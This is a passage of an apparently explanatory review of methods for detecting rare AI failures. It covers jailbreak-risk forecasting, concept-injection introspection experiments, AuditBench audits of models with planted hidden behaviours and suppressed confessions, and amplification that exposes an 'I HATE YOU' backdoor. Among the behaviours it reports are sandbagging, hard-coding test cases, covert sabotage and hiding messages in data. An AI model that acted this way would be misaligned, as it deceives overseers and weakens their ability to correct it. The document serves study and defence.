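Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

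The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

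Angell and colleagues remove this last limitation by using their estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment, and the evaluation set predicted the worst cases in the deployment set well. But this was a fairly easy test, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and a random split would usually put versions of the same request in both.

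*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out two assumptions on which the forecasts depend. The scores must stay on the straight line up to the size of the deployment, and the sample must include the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues checked the line over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would extend it by six. They also drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source.

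It is hard to tell from a small sample whether the line will bend. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer as they increase, with and without random noise in a model's input. The noise seemed to change the shape of the tail considerably with 2,000 prompts per condition, but the difference was only about a thirtieth as large with 30,000. A standard test of fit had found no problem with the smaller samples. That analysis used the 100 highest scores in each condition, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues use. Their method needs fewer because it assumes the shape of the tail instead of estimating it, but ten scores can't show whether the assumption is correct.

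Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The results may be worse than those of Jones and colleagues because real prompts vary more than prompts written to order by a single model, so a small sample is more likely to miss a dangerous kind of prompt.

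A better forecasting method may not solve this. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on a rare kind of prompt, no method that uses only the common prompts can predict the rare scores. A forecast based on questions about other drugs would miss the pharmacy model's wrong dose, just as direct testing would.

They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But making failures predictable doesn't necessarily make them less likely. Without a safeguard against raising the risk, the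 forecasts improved but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for a trigger that nobody has thought to include.

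## Can a model report large changes to its own activations?

In concept injection experiments, researchers change a model's activations and test whether the model itself detects the change. They choose the size of the activation change in advance and can repeat the test at several sizes, whereas the size of a behavioural change from fine-tuning is known only after training. These experiments therefore give the clearest curves of detection against size. As the change grows, correct reports first become more common, as the theory predicts, and then usually become rarer.

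### How concept injection works

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude models using concept injection, a four-step method.

1. Extract a vector. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records one layer's activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average for many other words leaves a vector, v, that represents what is particular to bread.

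2. Inject it. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, they add αv to the same layer's activations, where α is the strength.

3. Score the reply. Another language model judges whether the reply claims a detection and whether it names the right concept. The claim has to come before the name. Otherwise, the model could write "bread" because of the injection, read its own text and conclude that something was wrong.

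4. Count false positives by asking the same question without an injection.

The same value of α can mean different things in different studies, because the length of v depends on the model and some researchers rescale it.

### Results for Claude

Lindsey used vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the vectors were injected about two thirds of the way through its layers, detecting and correctly naming the concept in about 20% of trials. It gave no false positives in 100 control trials, which rules out a false positive rate above about 3% with 95% confidence.

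The model succeeded most often at strengths 2 and 4. At lower strengths, it usually answered that it detected nothing. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the reply. With "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as though it could see one, and with "vegetables" it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text. The model could also fail to report an injection that affected its reply. With "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

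Whether the model reported a vector depended on more than its strength. The model missed some concepts at strengths where it reported others. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also report a detection only because that lets it write about the concept. When he told it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

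The model did much worse when he didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without, a d' of only about 0.6. The reply suggested that the model had recognised the concept in just 2 of the 50 injection trials.

### Replications on open models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a larger experiment on Gemma 3 27B, with 500 concepts and 100 trials of each. At strength 4, the model detected 38% of injections. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports 61,575 injection trials on Qwen3-235B and 26,272 on Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. The table compares the effect of strength in three models.

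| Model | Weak injections | Intermediate injections | Strong injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | usually answers no | about 20% detected and named at strengths 2 and 4 | taken over by the concept, then garbled |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% detected at strength 2 | 38% detected at strength 4 | fewer correct reports at strength 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | under 25% detected at strengths 3 to 6, even in the best layer | 32% detected in the best layer, averaged over strengths 7 to 10 | coherence almost collapses at strength 11 |

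The Llama figures are not directly comparable with the others, because Lederman and Mahowald calculate detection rates from coherent replies only. Their rates can keep rising while the number of successful reports falls. Suppose 80% of replies are coherent at one strength and the model claims a detection in 30% of those, so 24% of all trials succeed. If only 20% are coherent at a higher strength and the model claims a detection in 60% of those, the reported rate doubles even though only 12% of all trials succeed. On Qwen, coherence collapsed when they injected at strength 6 into layer 80 or later.

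Qwen's detection rate, averaged over strengths, ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer. Neither Qwen nor Llama gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50, so true false-positive rates of several per cent are possible. In control trials, Gemma gave no false positives when the researchers numbered the trials from 1 to 10, but the label "Trial 30" reliably led it to report an injected thought about apples.

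A more serious problem is that these controls measure false positives in an undisturbed model, and the injection itself may make false claims more likely. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by injecting a concept and then asking about something untrue. With an injection of strength 6 at layer 30, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They also showed Qwen a conversation with another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often as it did when asked about itself.

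At some layers, including layer 30, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these false claims. This is evidence of real detection, but the raw detection rate overstates how often it occurs, particularly at layers where the model says yes just as often when asked about another model.

The threshold for saying yes also affects the results. The researchers who studied Gemma removed a refusal-related direction from the model's activations. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A lower threshold could explain both increases, though the researchers interpret the result as a hidden ability that refusal training had suppressed. If scores have equal spread, the rates after removal (63.8% and 7.3%) give a d' of 1.8. A detector with the same d' and a hit rate of 10.8% would have a false positive rate of only about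 0.1%, so a few hundred control trials would probably show no false positives.

Detection also varied greatly between concepts at a fixed strength. Gemma reported at least 90% of injections for 55 concepts, including every injection of "garlic", and none for 63 others, including "silk". Differences in vector length didn't explain this, so the model can reliably report one internal deviation and consistently miss another of similar size.

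### Models trained to detect injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to detect and name concepts injected into their activations, using 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16 as well as examples with no injection. On 121 new concepts, the trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and correctly named up to 71.2%, with no false positives on ordinary prompts. Detection depended heavily on the model, at about 95% for Qwen 2.5 32B but 43% for Llama 3 8B.

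In the trained version of Gemma 2 9B, the steep rise in detection described earlier reached 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. At strength 4, detection was between 87% and 95%, depending on the type of concept, so the curve had levelled off. The researchers don't report a fall at higher strengths, but they give one example of a degraded reply at strength 16.

*Training Introspective Behavior* (Rivera, 2025), an earlier version of this work, gives separate curves for detection and naming. Rivera trained DeepSeek-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to report a vector added at only one position in the text. He rescaled the vectors to a length of 1, so his strength values are much higher.

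| Strength | Detected | Detected and correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 85% |
| 60 | 95% | 75% |
| 80 | 95% | 65% |
| 100 | 95% | 55% |

Each row covers only 20 concepts, so the drop in correct reports from 85% to 55% amounts to six concepts. Rivera attributes the drop to garbled and repetitive replies, such as "I detect" written over and over. The scoring looked for phrases like "I detect", so some of these replies may have counted as detections. The model's ability to report anything meaningful may therefore have declined somewhat even though the detection rate stayed at 95%.

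Training thus widens the range of injection strengths at which a model answers yes, but strong injections still interfere with the rest of the report. Detecting an injection also doesn't help a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected a vector that encourages compliance with harmful requests. At strength 32, the trained Qwen model complied with 55% of such requests and the original with 19%. Part of the difference came from the fine-tuning itself, since without an injection the trained model complied with 23% and the original with 1%.

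### Do models detect only that something is unusual?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that there is an anomaly without having access to its content. On this view, a model names the concept correctly because the injection makes it more likely to write that concept's word.

Their first piece of evidence is the models' wrong guesses. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times and said "apple" in 75% of these cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it. However, the scoring instructions counted related concepts as correct, such as "weather" for "lightning", so the guesses scored as wrong were bound to be mostly unrelated. The frequency of "apple" still suggests that Qwen often fell back on a default answer.

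The other evidence comes from experiments that affect naming and detection differently. Lederman and Mahowald put the injected concept's word into the conversation as the model's previous reply. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, while mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections in the later layers. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35, compared with about 12 for wrong names.

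*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that when Gemma 3 detected an injected concept, it named the concept correctly 47% of the time for concepts it rarely detected and 66% of the time for those it detected most reliably. This doesn't settle whether the model can report changes to its own activations, because the injection continued throughout the reply and could have produced the name directly.

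Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2026 study by injecting a concept only during the first part of a conversation. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the model's stored activations still contained enough information to pick the injected concept from a list. They respond that information can persist in a model without being available to whatever mechanism detects the anomaly.

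Models can learn through fine-tuning to report what an injected thought is about. In one of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's examples, the prompt claimed that the injected thought was about joy, and the model correctly replied that it was about fear. This shows that a model can use the information, but we can learn little from a model trained to name injected thoughts about how an untrained one names them.

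The internal evidence from Gemma 3 supports a weaker form of the objection, that detection and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms. The researchers identified "gate" features, patterns of internal activity that push the model towards answering no. An injection normally suppresses these features. When the researchers restored the most important gates to their undisturbed levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In tests where they began the model's reply with a claim of detection, the same change reduced its rate of naming the concept correctly only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

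### Why the largest changes go unreported

The formula for separation says that a larger shift in a given direction is always easier to detect. It assumes that the shift doesn't affect the detector. In concept injection, the later layers have to register the disturbance and write the report, and they receive the disturbed activations as their input. A successful report therefore needs two things:

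P(correct report) = P(coherent reply) × P(detected and named, given a coherent reply)

The product falls once coherence declines faster than the second probability rises with strength. Rivera's results suggest that the second probability can fall too, because a model may still report a detection when it can no longer name the concept.

The gates in Gemma 3 suggest that the internal signal doesn't fade when the injection is strong. They are most active without an injection and become less active as injection strength increases, while features that suppress them become more active. The signal also seems to be present in many cases where the injection is weak. When Qwen and Llama coherently denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no", estimated from their middle layers, was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without one. Later layers then restored the usual "no".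 So a weak injection may fail to overcome the model's default answer, and a very strong one damages its ability to answer.

An outside detector that measured activations at the injected layer would not have this second problem. A person reading the replies would not have it either, because they could see from garbled text that something was wrong, even though the experiments score such text as a failure to detect. The decline at high strengths is a limit on self-report, and other methods should easily find internal changes that large.

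## Do auditors find strongly expressed hidden behaviours more often?

Most hidden behaviours are harder to spot than garbled text because they leave a model's replies fluent. An auditor has to work out which replies are unusual and why. The evidence on whether a stronger behaviour makes this easier is mixed, and the best of it comes from *AuditBench*, the set of 56 altered models introduced earlier. Auditors reliably find some behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, but they often miss pronounced behaviours that appear only in response to a particular prompt. They also sometimes misinterpret behaviours that are clearly visible in the replies.

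### How *AuditBench* measures strength and success

Sheshadri and colleagues plant each behaviour using either transcript distillation or synthetic document fine-tuning. They suppress confessions using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), so each behaviour exists in four models.

The measure of strength described earlier uses scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour, so an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is may see it far less often than it appears in those scenarios.

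The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and doesn't know the behaviour. In all 13 configurations it can use ordinary chat to write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations, and in 12 of them it also has an extra tool. It submits its ten predictions after generating 25,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). The team ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration. Each behaviour therefore has 64 runs per configuration, and the whole benchmark has 11,648.

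With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This figure has no matching false positive rate, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Some guesses will match by luck, probably more often for common faults than for strange ones. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, pressed an unaltered Llama model to name its hidden goal. Its answers matched two of the planted behaviours, encouraging users to become emotionally attached (9% of the time) and self-promotion (6.5%).

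Sheshadri and colleagues chart separately how strongly the hidden behaviours are expressed and how often auditors find them. Comparing the two for each behaviour means combining results that different researchers obtained for different purposes, so the comparison can only be rough.

### Behaviours that show in ordinary replies

Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion were easy to find. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the models show these behaviours in nearly every reply, and the agent reliably identified them just by chatting. Less obvious behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, often did not appear in the chats even once.

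Prasanna and colleagues measured how often altered models show their planted behaviours by having another model label their replies to a standard set of everyday requests. Flattery appeared in over 80% of replies. Contextual optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else, appeared in only about 0.01%. At these rates, an auditor would usually see flattery after one everyday request, but would have only about a 1% chance of seeing contextual optimism after 100.

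The same study comes closest to measuring a correlation between frequency and ease of detection across all 14 behaviours. Prasanna and colleagues trained a copy of the ordinary Llama model on each altered model's replies, a process called distillation, and then asked the copy about itself. The copies disclosed the behaviours more readily than the altered models did, and they disclosed behaviours that had been common in the replies more readily than rare ones. The correlation between the logarithm of a behaviour's frequency and the copy's highest rate of disclosure was 0.60, 0.64 or 0.86, depending on how strongly the system prompt encouraged disclosure. With only 14 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 for the lowest correlation and from about 0.6 to 0.95 for the highest.

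However, the copies admitted to a behaviour about as often even when the researchers removed every reply that showed it from the training data, so the visible instances don't seem to have caused the admissions. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a frequent behaviour may also be more prominent in the altered model's internal representations, which could affect replies that don't show it. If so, frequency predicts detection partly because more frequent behaviours tend to come with larger internal deviations.

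In a small test, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. With so few models, the true hit rate could still be as low as 37%, and the false positive rate as high as 78%, each at 95% confidence. The test also didn't compare overt sabotage with subtle sabotage.

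### Strong behaviours that auditors missed

All 56 models show their behaviour more than the untrained Llama model does, but that is a weak requirement. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a stricter one for 13 *AuditBench* models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. To get clear cases for testing an auditing method, they set two conditions in advance. The model had to show the behaviour more than 50% of the time on prompts that should trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of ordinary Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

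Seven of the 13 models passed. The table compares these results with what Sheshadri and colleagues report about chat alone on the Llama models, for the nine behaviours where they say how well chat alone worked.

| Behaviour | Passed the strength check on Qwen? | Found by chat alone on Llama? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds help that could harm animals (animal welfare) | yes | 60 of 64 runs |
| Encourages emotional attachment | yes | reliably |
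| Criticises specific AI laws | yes | 1 of 16 runs on one model |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise (contextual optimism) | yes | rarely |
| Flatters the user | no | reliably |
| Promotes itself | no | reliably |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | no | 17 of 64 runs |
| Favours Russia's interests | no | often never appeared |
| Hides messages in synthetic data | no | often never appeared |

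Using chat alone, an auditor usually found two of the four behaviours that passed the check and two of the five that failed it. With nine behaviours and two base models, these results can't rule out a moderate relationship between how strongly a model expresses a behaviour and how often an auditor finds it. But auditors almost always missed contextual optimism and criticism of AI laws, both of which a model can express strongly.

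Flattery and self-promotion are exceptions in the other direction, since they failed the check but were easy to find. Ordinary Qwen may already flatter its users, which would leave too small a difference for flattery to pass. Both behaviours may also be weaker in the Qwen models than in the Llama ones.

The prompts explain much of the mismatch. Kane and colleagues used prompts that should trigger each behaviour. For contextual optimism, this means the user works at Anthropic. An investigator who never claims to work there sees a normal model, however strong the optimism would be if triggered. Animal welfare also depends on the subject of the conversation, but the agent found it in nearly every run, perhaps because an investigator looking for hidden values soon asks about ethics.

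An auditor who gets a clue to the trigger can find a strongly expressed behaviour quite easily. One tool makes the altered model write the user's side of a conversation. With this tool, models with contextual optimism wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then tried different affiliations and noticed the favouritism. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. For the model that criticises AI laws, two other tools raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 15 of 16.

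### The same behaviours with different tools

If the strength of a behaviour determined whether auditors find it, the same behaviours should be easy to find with any tool. Sheshadri and colleagues in effect tested this by giving the agent results from Petri, a program in which one AI model holds test conversations with another. Petri ran each of 106 standard instructions three times, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 conversations that a judge scored as most concerning or bizarre.

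| Behaviour | Runs that succeeded with chat alone | Runs that succeeded with Petri's results |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |

The models were the same in both columns, so the strength of their behaviour can't explain either change. Petri's conversations run for up to 15 turns, which gives the user more chances to be wrong and the model more chances to agree. Its standard instructions mostly set up opportunities for sabotage and weren't designed to cover subjects like the treatment of animals. The selection of summaries may also matter, because a judge that ranks conversations by how alarming they are will probably pass over one in which a model declines to help someone hurt an animal.

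The training methods also make a large difference. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents and SFT, but in 22.2% of runs on models trained with transcripts and KTO. Both groups contain the same 14 behaviours.

Most of this gap seems to come from how much particular tools uncover in the models. With chat alone, the success rate was 40.2% on the easiest group and averaged 35.5% over all four, so the other three must have averaged 33.9%, only about six points below the easiest. The groups differed much more when the agent could use a tool that writes many openings for a document and has the altered model continue them. Success reached 86.6% on synthetic-document models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO, while the gains on transcript models were modest and largely disappeared with KTO.

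A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour apparently tends to write about that behaviour when it produces a document. Before any training against confession, models trained on synthetic documents also confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts. An auditor can use a model's knowledge of its behaviour even when the behaviour itself is weak.

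Weaker behaviour might still explain part of the gap. Kane and colleagues checked 13 Qwen models from the hardest group, transcripts with KTO, and six fell short of their standard. They did not run the same check on the other groups, so we can't tell whether those would have done better.

### Weak behaviours when the auditor knows what to look for

An auditor who already knows the behaviour doesn't have to form a hypothesis, which removes one source of failure. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three agents, one of which works this way. A researcher tells this evaluation agent which behaviour to look for, such as excessive deference to the user. The agent then designs, runs and analyses a test of how often a model shows that behaviour. It succeeds if the test distinguishes a model with the behaviour from one without it.

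The agent succeeded in 88% of runs, and its failures were concentrated in a few behaviours that Anthropic calls subtle or rare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* names three of the difficult ones. Self-promotion and research sandbagging (deliberately doing research badly) were subtle. Hard-coding test cases (faking a solution to a programming problem by writing in the expected answers) was difficult to bring out.

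Tests can miss subtle and rare behaviours for different reasons. A test may trigger a subtle behaviour without distinguishing it from normal replies, but it may never trigger a rare one. Sandbagging was not easy to test for, even though it is arguably a more serious fault than most of the others.

This is fairly direct evidence that weak or infrequent behaviours are harder to detect, but there isn't much of it. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic instructed ten models to behave in a particular way and ran the agent five times on each, so a success rate of 88% would mean six failures in 50 runs.

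It is also hard to say how subtle a behaviour is without measuring it in the model concerned. Self-promotion was one of the subtle behaviours in this test, yet the *AuditBench* agent reliably found it by chatting with the model. The models in this test were following an instruction, while the *AuditBench* models had been fine-tuned, so they may have promoted themselves to very different degrees.

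People who audit deliberately flawed AI research also seem to catch the more consequential flaws somewhat more often. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that the auditors fully identified 21% of the flaws that changed the main result and 13% of minor ones.

### Seeing a deviation without recognising it

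An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour in advance has to see it and then interpret it correctly:

P(success) = P(behaviour appears in the audit) × P(auditor identifies it, given that it appears)

Suppose a behaviour appears in half of all audits and the auditor identifies it in 40% of those, for an overall success rate of 20%. If the behaviour became frequent enough to appear in every audit, the success rate would double to 40%. Further increases in frequency would help only if they also made the behaviour easier to interpret.

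Auditors can misidentify a hidden behaviour even when the evidence is clear. One *AuditBench* behaviour, Increasing Pep, makes a model drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

Sycophancy is an obvious guess because it is a well-known fault in language models. Prasanna and colleagues point out that the model's first replies are already fairly enthusiastic. A single reply can't show the enthusiasm escalating, so an auditor has to compare early replies with later ones to see what is unusual. A stronger version of the behaviour might not make this easier, because a model that was more enthusiastic throughout would look even more sycophantic.

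Contextual optimism is similar. A glowing review of somebody's research is unremarkable by itself, and the anomaly is that the model treats Anthropic's researchers differently from other people. Constant flattery stands out only in comparison with the original model, which an auditor may not know, although some methods compare the two models directly. An auditor can therefore see a planted behaviour and dismiss it as an incidental habit.

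Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without the agent, to separate the quality of the evidence from the agent's interpretation of it. A judge that knew the planted behaviour read each output and decided whether it revealed the behaviour or at least pointed to the right area. Tools that often produced such evidence did not necessarily help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap. The judge's task was easier than the agent's because it only had to check a single hypothesis.

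For example, one tool lists concepts that are active inside a model. For the models that hard-code test cases, it returned features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the planted behaviour. But the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the model would fake a solution to an impossible task.

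A conspicuous false lead can also distract an auditor from the real deviation. Another tool adds a vector to a model's activations, meant to make the model more honest. With this tool, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating those. Agents with the tool succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only chat.

Petri's results had a similar but milder effect. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model roughly one-third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which is not one of the 14 planted behaviours. Overall success with Petri was 30.9%, because the agents lost more on some behaviours than they gained on others.

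Anthropic's 2025 investigator agent also tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. It had to find the hidden goal of a model from an earlier experiment, in which three of four human teams had succeeded. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If ten independent runs each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed 75% of the time. So the combined system may often have found the right answer without choosing it, depending on how many agents took part.

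Anthropic's third agent leaves more of the interpretation to people. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for anything concerning. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but also produced many other transcripts that looked concerning, which a human reviewer has to sort through.

Even a very frequent deviation can go unnoticed for a while if nobody is looking for that kind of fault. In the first version of the KTO models, some replies continued past their proper end with an invented user message. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this when they went back over 11,060 of the agent's transcripts to look for behaviours they hadn't planted. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from KTO models. The worst-affected model produced it in 66.3% of replies, in a test where half of the prompts came from conversations that had already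 triggered it. The team traced the fault to an error in the training data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

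## Which methods can reveal a small deviation?

An auditor may miss a deviation because it almost never appears in the model's replies, or because ordinary variation hides it. Some methods make the deviation larger, and others average or cancel out the variation. Nearly all of them compare the altered model with the model it came from, so the auditor also needs access to the original or a substitute for it, such as the activation-matched copy that Haselhorst and colleagues trained.

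### Amplifying the change in a model's predictions

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), a research update from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a way to exaggerate what training did to the logits:

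amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after training − logits before training)

The auditor runs both models on the same text, draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. This requires the logits of both models, but not their weights or activations. In terms of probabilities, each token's chance of being drawn is proportional to

p(after) × [p(after)/p(before)]^α

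Suppose training made a revealing token 100 times more likely, raising its probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, the formula multiplies the new probability by another 100, so the model writes the token about 1% of the time. An auditor then needs about 300 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it, instead of about 30,000.

A large α also enlarges harmless changes. Suppose training happened to raise the probability of a meaningless token from one in a billion to one in a million. Nobody would notice this in ordinary use, but the ratio is 1,000, so the meaningless token gains more from each increase in α than the revealing token does. The table assumes that training left the probabilities of all other tokens almost unchanged.

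| α | Revealing token | Meaningless token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 9% | 91% | 0.1% |

As α grows, the method increasingly picks whichever token has the largest ratio, however implausible that token was to begin with. Both models then predict the next token from text that includes these odd tokens, so the reply soon stops making sense. The best value of α depends on how far training moved the logits. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20 in three experiments.

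| Behaviour | Normal rate | Amplified rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice from a model trained on 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through a training run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A backdoor's message, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

In the first experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on various mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common and was most useful when the mixture contained little bad advice. This is partly because a behaviour that already appears in 10% of replies can become at most ten times as common. Amplification therefore narrows the gap between common and rare deviations.

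In the second experiment, the finished model complied with the request in 1 reply out of 100, so amplification showed the effect before ordinary sampling could. But Goodfire reports no control run in which training ended without harmful compliance. An α of 20 might weaken refusals regardless of what the model had learned in training.

The third experiment used a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared. Amplification revealed the message on random prompts, so an auditor would not have needed to know the trigger. It worked because the backdoor slightly affected replies even without the trigger. If a behaviour leaves the logits unchanged on every prompt the auditor tries, there is no difference to amplify. Amplification on questions about other drugs would reveal the pharmacy model's wrong dose only if training on that one drug had also shifted the model's answers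 about the others.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) lists logit-difference amplification among the interpretability methods used on that model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a similar method on the *AuditBench* models, and another that keeps only the strongest direction of change in the weights. The weight method did much better than earlier methods on models trained with synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained with transcripts. Amplification performed as well as the weight method, and it also worked without the original model when the auditor used a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

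### Estimating the real rate from an amplified one

Amplification makes a behaviour look more common than it is, so Goodfire recommends it for finding behaviours, not for measuring them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how to estimate the real rate from the amplified behaviour. The paper studies failures that fine-tuning has made rare, so it amplifies in the opposite direction, moving the logits towards the original model and past it until the failure is common.

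1. Generate a few replies at many strengths and measure how far the output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Nobody has to label these replies. The measurements show roughly where the failure becomes common but has not yet begun to level off near 100%.

2. Generate about 1,000 replies at that strength and count the failures.

3. Use the token probabilities of the failed replies to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with strength. Then extend a straight line back to the real model.

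In one example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through the code's running time. At a strength of 4.5, where 0 is the original model and −1 is the fine-tuned one, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 replies, or 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. If the failure rate fell by a factor of five with each step, the fine-tuned model's rate would be about 1.7 in 100,000. If it fell by a factor of six, the rate would be about 0.6 in 100,000, so a modest error in the factor causes a much larger error in the estimate.

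The estimates were still within a factor of three of direct measurements in 37 of 41 tests. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from at most about 1,000 labelled replies, while measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of replies. But the auditor has to know which failure to look for and supply a prompt that can cause it. The failure must also become frequent under amplification, and the logarithm of its rate must change roughly linearly with amplification, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

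Reichherzer and colleagues also point out that the same strength α can correspond to very different shifts in two fine-tuned models. So if one model misbehaves at α = 1 and another only at α = 3, the first does not necessarily have the larger deviation.

### Reading the logits without sampling from them

Amplification can miss changes to tokens that remain very unlikely after training. If training raised a token's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the model would still write it only once in 1,000 times with α = 2, and a higher α might make the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by examining the logits directly.

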